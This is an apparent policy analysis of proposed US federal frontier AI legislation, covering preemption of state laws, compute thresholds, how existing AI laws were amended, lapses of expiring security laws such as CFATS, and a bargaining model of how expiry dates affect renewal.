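Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said that the House might vote on a combined AI bill in December. Instead, after Democrats won both houses of the next Congress, Trahan began to rewrite it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

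If Congress preempted only weaker state laws, the federal duties would become a minimum that states could exceed, which lawyers call a floor. A law that also blocks stricter state rules sets a ceiling. With a floor, the preemption's expiry date would matter much less, because states with stronger laws could enforce them all along.

A federal floor would also reduce the damage if the federal duties expired. If Illinois strengthened its audit rules beyond the federal ones, it could enforce them the whole time under a floor. A ceiling would block enforcement for as long as the preemption lasted, even if the federal duties had already lapsed. Once those duties were gone, a court would also have no federal standard for finding any state's law too weak.

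Someone would have to decide which laws are less stringent, though, and a law can be weaker on one point and stricter on another. California's law is weaker on reporting, since it gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. But California would treat a company with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI development spending over three years as a large developer and require a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company spent less than $1 billion.

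If courts compared whole statutes, either the federal or the state law would give way entirely. A developer might have to follow both a federal deadline and a state framework rule if courts compared individual provisions instead. Comparing provisions would protect the public better in some cases, but companies would lose much of the simplicity that Obernolte's office had promised them.

### What companies have asked for

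OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on June 2, two days before the Great American AI Act draft. Under the company's approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", Congress would first copy the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI would also have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release.

OpenAI's proposal asks for a "durable" federal framework that can evolve with the technology, and for institutions that update their standards. This is closer to the case for permanent laws that regulators can update than to the case for expiry dates. OpenAI does warn against locking today's industry structure into law, but proposes to avoid this by limiting the rules to the most serious risks.

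In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the proposal in detail and warns that Congress might preempt state laws quickly but enact the federal substitute slowly. The federal tests for some of the listed risks, including loss of control, do not yet exist, and neither does a profession of certified assessors. If that happened, state laws would be gone while CAISI was still working out how to do its job. The later starting dates in the FRONTIER Act would create a similar gap, though the bill asks less of the government than OpenAI does.

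Khan also sees a risk of regulatory capture when a body keeps revising its standards, so she wants any change to binding rules to go through public notice and comment. The FRONTIER Act requires this for all its regulations, which partly addresses her concern.

One of her examples is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. If the law had carried a three-year term starting at enactment, it would have expired before anyone knew what it required. Drafters of a temporary frontier AI law could avoid this by starting the term when the regulations take effect.

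Anthropic proposed a different testing system on June 10. According to Khan, it would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's system for aircraft, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The companies disagree about how much power the government should have, which is a separate issue from how long the law should last.

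Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected to the ten-year freeze in 2025 because it would have stopped states from regulating AI for a long period. His objection does not imply support for short-lived AI laws, since someone could share it and still want safety duties to be permanent.

The largest developers have moved closer together on the duties themselves. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent checks of AI systems. Fathom promotes such checks, so it has an interest in presenting them as mainstream, but OpenAI's proposal does include a yearly outside audit.

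NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort behind the June draft, but its policy director, Patrick Hedger, criticized the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and worried that the audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. In the statement Roll Call quotes, he asked the sponsors to change these rules and did not discuss their three-year limit. An expiry date would not address his concern, because a trade secret leaked while the law is in force would stay public after it expires.

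ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that some in the industry opposed the draft and that many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House. Companies that make AI products without training frontier models would have gained from the broad preemption proposed in June, and many would have avoided the heavier duties. They stood to lose more than OpenAI when the July bill narrowed the preemption to catastrophic risk.

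Large developers have some reason not to demand that their duties expire. They already publish safety frameworks, so much of the federal duty would require little extra from them. They might also find it hard to get permanent preemption while asking for temporary duties, since opponents would point to the top right cell of the table. If the duties and preemption expired together, they would have to follow several state laws again. A permanent package may therefore suit them better than a temporary one, even if they dislike some of the rules.

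This calculation would change if Congress adopted stricter duties. A developer willing to accept permanent yearly audits might want an expiry date on a rule that lets officials block its releases.

### What safety groups have asked for

The safety groups that responded to the June draft objected mainly to the preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called it a "generational mistake". He argued that states had stepped in on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the bill would stop them from responding to new harms. ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation.

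Carson did not treat the three-year limit as an answer. The Utah legislator who called three years "a lifetime in AI" had made the same point. On this view, a block on state laws could do most of its harm before it expires, because states could not act during the years when AI changes fastest. A time limit would address this concern only if it were very short or if the preemption ended early when new risks appeared.

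Carson's statement did not address the expiry of the developers' duties. ARI's paper on California's law calls for a federal agency that can strengthen the rules, which suggests that the group would prefer duties that last. But a preference for updating rules does not rule out a renewal vote, as the June draft shows.

Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft bill's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought it did too little to protect Americans from advanced AI and did not justify preempting the states' own safeguards. He said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it preempts, and he cited state laws on child safety and consumer protection that do more than the draft would have.

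His test is useful for judging expiry dates, although he did not apply it to them. The federal duties would have to match what the states had lost throughout the preemption. A law fails the test if its duties expire before the preemption does, or if the preemption starts before the duties, as it would under the July text of the FRONTIER Act. If both start and end together, the law could pass if its duties are strong enough.

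According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders outside the AI industry, called in November for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Most of these would be new federal powers or duties, so the group would have to decide whether it wants them to end on a fixed date.

### Where lawmakers divide

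House Democrats were split over the June draft. Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia backed its release, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the commission complained that the draft did not match the scale of what was needed, which is an objection to its strength, not its term. Broadband Breakfast reported that Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda and might keep it separate if they thought Trahan had conceded too much on preemption.

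Subramanyam later described the FRONTIER Act as an imperfect but necessary first step that could pass. An expiry date would appeal to a legislator with this view because it would offer another chance to strengthen the law, although opponents could also use that chance to weaken it. Subramanyam did not say whether he regretted the removal of the expiry date.

Republicans are also divided. Obernolte and Houchin want one national standard instead of differing state laws, while Blackburn led the fight against the ten-year freeze. Axios reported in June that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Supporters of light regulation might want the duties to expire and the preemption to last, but a bill written that way would probably lose nearly all its Democratic votes.

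The content of the duties is less disputed. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said at the September conference where Obernolte spoke that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. That same week, he and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

Voters may want Congress to act without having a view on how long a law should last. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey which found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A legislator could use that result to support a permanent law, or a temporary one that might pass sooner.

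## Do permanent AI rules get stuck?

The case for expiry dates assumes that a permanent rule tends to stay in place even if it is wrong. Governments have been writing rules for advanced AI only since 2023, so the evidence is limited, and it is mixed. One number from the first American rules appears in almost every later frontier law and bill. But over the same period, the European Union, New York, Colorado and California all changed AI laws that had no expiry date.

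### A threshold that outlived its executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no publicly known model had reached at the time. The order also covered data centers able to perform 10^20 operations a second. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that both figures were placeholders for better criteria that the Secretary of Commerce was to set.

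The Commerce Department never replaced the threshold. Its draft reporting rule of September 2024 kept 10^26, and President Trump revoked the order four months later. By then, California legislators had put the threshold into SB 1047, together with the $100 million cost test. After the governor vetoed that bill, they dropped the cost test and kept 10^26 in SB 53. New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

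The FRONTIER Act in Congress does too. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286 also used it. That bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Much of this is copying. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier rules in the June 2026 federal draft closely tracked those of the three states.

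### What training computation misses

The threshold made sense in 2023, when most of a model's ability came from pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Developers could roughly forecast performance from the computation and data they used, and only a few companies could afford the largest training runs. Officials could therefore tell in advance which companies to watch.

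Developers now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, depend heavily on it. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier.

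The American definitions partly address this criticism. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. But the total is less informative than it used to be, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more skill at programming or mathematics than one used for pretraining. Two models with the same total can therefore have very different abilities.

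Computation at the time of use doesn't count toward the threshold, however large it is. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, too few for the law to cover it. A user then has the model try 500 times to find a flaw in a program, and a testing tool picks out the attempt that works. The model may do better this way than a larger, regulated model that gets only one attempt.

Better training methods are a further problem because they reduce the computation needed to produce a given ability. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves on the order of 400 percent a year. If that means a fivefold gain, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce in 2026 would take 2 × 10^25 in 2027 and 4 × 10^24 in 2028. The law would then cover the first models with that ability but not later ones that are just as dangerous.

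The threshold can also become too low. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and Ball warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. Legislators should therefore lower the threshold over time if they want to keep covering the same abilities, but raise it if they want to cover only the leading companies.

This disagreement had reached Congress by October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic was then promoting its own draft bill to lawmakers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported a complaint from the technology investor David Sacks that the draft set the threshold at 10^25 and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

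Ball would regulate companies instead of models, partly because developers already update their models almost every week and may one day train them continuously. The state laws partly do this through their revenue tests, but those tests apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

This criticism is mainly a reason to expect that the 10^26 threshold will need to change, perhaps soon. It doesn't prove that the threshold has already failed. The leading developers may all be above it anyway, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* acknowledges that experts disagreed about whether pretraining was reaching its limits. The paper appeared in 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs.

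### Did the number get stuck?

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois voted for the 10^26 compute threshold five times between 2024 and 2026, counting the vetoed SB 1047 and both versions of New York's law. Each time they could have chosen a different number. The threshold has therefore survived several votes, whereas supporters of expiry dates worry about rules that survive because nobody holds a vote.

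Legislators have sensible reasons to copy the number. Developers find it easier to comply when every state uses the same definition, and a familiar number gives negotiators one less thing to argue about. Legislators may also have considered the criticism and found no better measure that developers could apply before training. An expiry date wouldn't remove any of these reasons, so a legislature that had to renew its frontier law in 2030 might copy the number again.

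The FRONTIER Act could make the threshold harder to change, because officials could raise it but not lower it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also notes this limit. The limit can conflict with the bill's own standard. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, officials must set the threshold so that it covers models that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware.

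If a review found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could now help build a biological weapon, that standard would require a lower threshold, but the official could not set one. States could not impose their own reporting or audit rules on these models if courts read the bill's preemption as covering smaller models too. The official could raise the threshold with only a regulation, which could take effect 180 days after publication.

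The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies, but a power that works in only one direction makes one kind of mistake much easier to correct than the other. Trahan's rewrite of the bill may change this.

### AI laws that changed without an expiry date

The table shows how long lawmakers took to change four other AI laws. It counts from the month in which the law was signed.

| Law | Signed | Changed | Time taken | Effect on the start date |
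|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | June 2024 | July 2026 | 25 months | 12 to 16 months later |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | March 2026 | 3 months | Duties begin January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act, first change | May 2024 | August 2025 | 15 months | 5 months later |
| Colorado AI Act, replacement | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 months | A further 6 months later |
| California AI Transparency Act | September 2024 | October 2025 | 13 months | 7 months later |

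**European Union.** The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were late.

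The Commission first suggested a sunrise clause, under which the duties would begin when the standards were ready or on a set final date, whichever came first. The final law, known as the Omnibus, sets the dates at December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also tightens the act by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. It didn't postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

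New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would pass agreed changes in the next session, as New York governors often do. The amendment brought the act close to California's SB 53. It removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and created the oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

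Colorado's 2024 AI act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, soon objected that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. Legislators could not agree on amendments, so in August 2025 they delayed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the law in court.

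Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* (2026) reports that the new law dropped the duty of care and the mandatory impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system influences an important decision, and explain a bad outcome within 30 days. People can also ask for human review in some cases. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

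Colorado's new law is stricter than the old one in at least one respect, because it has no exemption for small businesses, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

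Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, admitted that the 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps ahead of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). On the same day, Polis signed a law that makes state agencies review their rules every five years. That would presumably include the rules the attorney general will write under the new AI law.

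Two weeks after signing SB 53 in September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several more AI laws. One of them, AB 853 by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, delayed the AI Transparency Act, which requires tools for identifying AI-generated content, and extended it to large online platforms. Another, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla, set safety rules for companion chatbots after parents blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. Neither changed SB 53. The legislature clearly returns to AI often, but passing a new law on chatbots is different from correcting an existing one on frontier models.

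### Changes made before the duties began

Lawmakers changed all four of these laws within about two years, though no expiry date forced them to. The laws therefore did not get stuck in the way supporters of expiry dates fear.

But in none of these cases had companies been under the duties long enough for anyone to learn how well the duties worked. Colorado legislators dropped impact assessments without seeing whether the assessments prevented discrimination. They relied on predictions from companies, the governor and civil society groups, much as they had when they passed the original law. Those predictions may have been right, but Gersen's argument for deciding again later assumes that legislators will have better evidence by then.

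The approaching start dates also put pressure on lawmakers. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, and Polis signed the Colorado replacement about six weeks before the original law was due to take effect. Companies would have had to comply if lawmakers had done nothing, so they had a strong reason to press for a change before the deadline. Once a law is in force and companies have paid for their compliance systems, that pressure may fade, and there is no longer a deadline for changing the law.

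A supporter of expiry dates could reasonably cite this as evidence that deadlines get legislatures to act. But the businesses lobbying before these deadlines wanted lighter or later duties. When a safety law is about to expire, a company that dislikes it can get what it wants if the legislature does nothing. So these cases show that legislatures can act in time to relieve companies, but they are weak evidence about whether legislatures would act in time to keep a safeguard.

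The changes also mostly loosened the rules. All four laws delayed duties or made them less demanding, though some added new ones. A permanent law that legislators can easily loosen but seldom tighten isn't stuck, but it may still fail to keep up with growing risks.

### States, Congress and the European Union

Congress has a much worse record on correcting technology laws. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the police need a warrant to get an email that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, the statute still lets them use a subpoena or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant. Storage was expensive in 1986, and legislators assumed people had abandoned any email they left on a server for six months. Most people now keep years of email online.

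In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. In April 2016 the House voted 419–0 to write that requirement into the statute. The bill stalled in the Senate, where some members wanted to add new surveillance powers to it. The House passed it again in 2017, and it stalled again. Congress has amended the act for other purposes, but the 180-day rule was still in the text nearly forty years after the act passed.

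A wrong rule can therefore survive in federal law even when almost nobody in one house defends it. An expiry date would have forced Congress to deal with the whole act. But if the Senate had still insisted on additions that the House rejected, the warrant requirement for newer email could have lapsed too. This is one statute, and people remember it because it got stuck, so it cannot show how often that happens.

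Congress has also been slow to pass AI laws. Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process", according to Saxena.

State legislatures pass far more AI bills than Congress does. According to an industry count cited by Broadband Breakfast, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Most of these were new laws, so the count is better evidence of how often legislators take up AI than of how readily they fix mistakes. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. A party with full control can amend a law more easily, whether or not the evidence supports the amendment.

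The European Union falls somewhere in between. It took more than three years to pass the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, but only about eight months to postpone part of it. A postponement is simpler than a redesign, and all the institutions knew the August deadline was coming, so eight months may be a poor guide to how long the EU would need to rewrite its rules for frontier models.

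These differences affect how useful an expiry date could be. The risk of being stuck with a bad permanent rule looks modest in a state like California, which amends its AI laws often. It looks much greater in Congress, especially for details that a statute doesn't let a regulator change. ARI's worry about Congress copying SB 53 into federal law is therefore reasonable, and more so if Congress also blocked the states from going further.

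### What nobody has been able to observe

California's privacy law is a rare example of a state technology law that was changed after it took effect. The California Consumer Privacy Act began to apply in January 2020. That November, voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure backed by the real estate developer Alastair Mactaggart, which made the act stricter and created an agency to enforce it. Because voters made the change directly, it is weak evidence about what legislators would do. Proposition 24 also restricted legislators to amendments that further its privacy aims, which makes the law harder to loosen.

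No frontier safety law has been in force long enough for a similar test. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's duties begin in January 2027, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies under them until August 2026.

To test whether a frontier AI law had become stuck, researchers would need to find a documented mistake in a duty that companies were already carrying out, then measure how long the legislature or regulator took to correct it. They would need cases where the correction tightened the law as well as cases where it loosened the law, because lobbyists would push harder for loosening.

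California may soon provide a first case. The Department of Technology's first yearly review is due by January 1, 2027. If the department recommends replacing the 10^26 threshold, the legislature will have to decide whether to change a number it has already approved twice.

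## Would a legislature renew the law in time?

No legislature has yet had to renew a frontier AI law, so the closest evidence comes from other American security laws. Congress has renewed some of these on time but let two lapse, in 2023 and 2025, although both had broad bipartisan support.

### Chemical plants: lapsed since July 2023

In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a program to keep terrorists from getting dangerous chemicals. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Each company wrote its own plan, as under the frontier AI laws, but a CFATS plan had to meet 18 standards and needed federal approval. Inspectors then checked whether the company was following it.

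In July 2023, the House voted 409–1 to extend the program for two years. The Senate was about to recess and could pass the bill quickly only if no senator objected. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on July 26, and the program expired two days later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), Paul argued that the program burdened businesses and duplicated other federal rules. The second complaint had some basis, because federal auditors had found in 2021 that six of eight other chemical security programs partly overlapped with this one.

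Paul had offered to let the chemical plant security program's renewal pass if the Senate attached his bill against duplicative programs, according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023). Axios expected Congress to renew the program that September because support was overwhelming. Congress had still not renewed it by mid-November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

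The lapse took away the government's power to inspect facilities, enforce their security plans and make companies report which dangerous chemicals they held. Kelly Murray ran chemical security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department responsible for the program. Four months after the lapse, she wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that before the lapse inspectors visited about 160 sites a month and found security gaps at more than a third of them. The agency also checked about 9,000 names a month against the federal terrorist watchlist. She estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired chemicals that needed better protection since the lapse.

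Murray added that the agency would probably have identified a suspected terrorist in those four months. This may be overstated. The department later counted 13 matches in about seven and a half years of vetting, or roughly one every seven months. At that rate, the chance of at least one match in four months is a little over 40 percent. The chance would be higher if most matches came after 2019, when the agency extended vetting to every facility in the program. A match also doesn't show that someone was planning an attack.

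Companies could keep their fences, cameras and guards, and CISA offered them advice through ChemLock, a voluntary program. But a company cannot check its workers against the watchlist, because only the government has access to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended in September 2026 that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting. The old vetting program had cost about $500,000 a year. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, the department rejected the recommendation because of legal, privacy and resource concerns.

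The voluntary help has also shrunk. From the end of fiscal year 2024 to the end of fiscal year 2025, the number of active CISA staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 to 52, and the agency dropped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. These job cuts were part of wider reductions across the government, not a result of the lapse.

Nobody has measured how far security at the plants declined. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of ending the program. GAO wanted to examine the old inspection data but found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. If Congress reconsiders the program, it will have less evidence about how well the program worked than it had in 2023.

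If a frontier AI law lapsed, it could leave a gap like the one in watchlist checks. Even a willing developer couldn't file a confidential incident report with an office that had lost the authority to keep the report confidential.

### Cyber threats: two lapses and three extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress gave it an expiry date because members had serious concerns about the powers it created, according to Lawfare (2025). The table's dates come from *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that cites CISA and the Congressional Research Service.

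| Period | Status | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force | The ten-year term ran out |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed | Congress extended the law to January 30 |
| November 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force | The first extension ran out |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed | Congress extended the law to September 30 |
| February to December 11, 2026 | In force | A third extension, signed on September 2, had moved the end date from September 30 |

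Congress put all three extensions in government funding bills. Both times the law lapsed, government funding ran out the same day because Congress was deadlocked over spending unrelated to cybersecurity.

A longer renewal has wide support, but Paul, who by then chaired the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he would support a long-term renewal if the Senate adopted his amendment to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, sponsored bills to extend the law through fiscal year 2035, but said Paul would not let a long-term extension go forward.

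The lapses removed legal protection from new sharing but not from information that companies had shared before September 30, 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies did not stop sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. The damage was much milder than in the chemical program, partly because companies could do most of what the law encouraged without the government's help.

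These renewals left the law out of date. Congress passed it years before generative AI, and Daniel would like it to cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But he asked for a medium-length extension of the existing text first, to give legislators time to revise it. By then Congress had acted three times to save the law, keeping the old text each time.

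Congress may still pass a revision. The House's version of the annual defense bill would extend the cyber sharing law through 2035 and add definitions for AI, and 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep that section. The Senate had not begun debate on its own version after a procedural vote failed 50–46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

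### Renewals that came on time

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress created the power in 2008 and set it to expire on December 31, 2012. The Senate passed a five-year renewal by 73 votes to 23 on December 28, and President Obama signed it on December 30.

The deadline forced a decision, but it left little time to improve the law. Senators rejected all the amendments offered that week. The bill's supporters argued that any change would send it back to the House with only days left. A legislature that starts late can therefore renew a law on time without learning anything from the process.

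Congress had also renewed the chemical program on time before it lapsed. The Senate introduced and passed a three-year extension in July 2020 (Security Magazine, *US Senate passes bill to extend CFATS*, 2020), and it became law on July 22, a day before the program would have expired. Three years later, the House voted almost unanimously for another extension, but one senator's objection prevented quick passage.

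A current case comes closer to what supporters of expiry dates hope for. FirstNet, a national communications network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, will lose its authority in February 2027 unless Congress renews it. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that the service was not sufficiently available during the 2023 Maui wildfires and that senior FirstNet officials had tried to interfere with audits. The House responded in April 2026 by passing a renewal bill that would tighten supervision of the network. The Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November, according to *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

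These cases can't show how often Congress renews laws on time, because there are few of them and lapses get more attention than renewals. But they show that overwhelming support doesn't guarantee renewal. Even chemical companies' trade associations wanted to keep the program that lapsed. A frontier AI law that some developers opposed might be harder to renew. But it might also get more public attention, which would make its renewal harder for a single senator to block.

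### How an expiry date shifts bargaining power

An expiry date can also change what legislators agree to when they renew a law. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They studied officials who propose a level of public spending to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. The worse that level is for the voters, the more spending the officials can get them to accept.

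The same reasoning applies to a frontier AI law. In a simple example, strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest imaginable), and the present law is at 6. A skeptic who prefers a law at 2 and a supporter who prefers one at 7 must both agree to any change. Each likes a law less the farther it is from their preferred point, in either direction. One of them makes a single proposal, and if the other rejects it, the fallback position applies.

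| Skeptic prefers | Fallback | Result if the skeptic proposes | Result if the supporter proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 (the law is permanent) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 (the law expires, leaving nothing) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 (the law expires, leaving state laws) | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 (the law expires, leaving nothing) | 5 | 7 |

If the law is permanent, its strictness stays at 6. The skeptic would agree only to a weaker law and the supporter only to a stricter one, so neither can propose a change that the other would accept.

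If the law expires and leaves nothing, the supporter is in a much weaker position. The skeptic will accept anything between 0 and 4, because 4 is as far from the skeptic's preferred level of 2 as 0 is. The supporter will accept anything above 0. A skeptic who writes the proposal can therefore get 2, while a supporter who writes it can get 4, or very slightly less, since at exactly 4 the skeptic is indifferent between renewal and lapse. If they negotiate instead, the result will be between 2 and 4. All these outcomes are weaker than the original law.

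State laws at level 5 protect the supporter, who will reject any federal renewal below 5, while the skeptic will reject any above it. A renewal will therefore be set at 5, and without a renewal the state laws still apply. The supporter loses this protection if the federal block on state laws outlasts the federal duties.

In the last row, the skeptic prefers a law at 5. A law at 7 is 2 steps from that preference and no law, at 0, is 5 steps away, so a supporter who writes the proposal can get 7. A permanent law would stay at 6, because the skeptic would refuse to make it stricter. An expiry date can therefore tighten a law as well as weaken it. But if the skeptic writes the proposal, the result is 5, because the supporter also prefers that to no law.

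With a fallback of 0, a supporter can get a law up to twice as strict as the skeptic prefers, capped at the supporter's own preference of 7. So the supporter can make the law stricter than it is now whenever the skeptic prefers anything above 3. If the other party wants no law at all, the supporter gets nothing, because that party can wait for the law to lapse.

This helps explain why opponents might agree on an expiry date. If the skeptic prefers 5, the supporter does better with an expiring law than with a permanent one when the supporter's chance of writing the renewal is above 50 percent, and the skeptic does better when that chance is below 50 percent. Only one of them can be in charge when the law expires, but both will welcome the date if each expects to be the one in charge.

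With a 75 percent chance of writing the renewal, the supporter expects a law half a step from 7 on average, compared with one step for the permanent law. But an accidental lapse would leave the law 7 steps away, so a chance of about 8 percent that the law lapses for good is enough to cancel the advantage.

In these examples, the results change only because the fallback changes, not because anyone has learned more about whether the law works. Gersen's case for temporary laws, however, depends on legislators using better information. New evidence could change what each party prefers, but the outcome at renewal also depends on bargaining power.

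The model also has parties always renewing a law they prefer to nothing, but the chemical program is a counterexample. Real legislators misjudge each other, run out of time and bargain over several subjects at once. Paul's condition for renewing the cyber law concerned free speech, which can't be placed on a scale of how strictly to regulate information sharing. A senator who cares little about a law may let it lapse to pursue another goal.

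### A new Congress and the December 11 deadline

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, so they will write most of the proposals. But ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, four more than they have. President Trump can also veto bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, up to 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

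State laws are the current fallback. If the majority in Congress wanted a law at 7 and the president wanted one at 2, they could not agree to move away from 5 unless they traded something else, such as the block on state laws. The parties are less neatly divided than this, since members of each party disagree with one another about AI.

A three-year law passed in 2027 would come up for renewal under a different president. Democrats who vote for an expiry date because they expect to write the renewal are guessing that their party will win the 2028 election.

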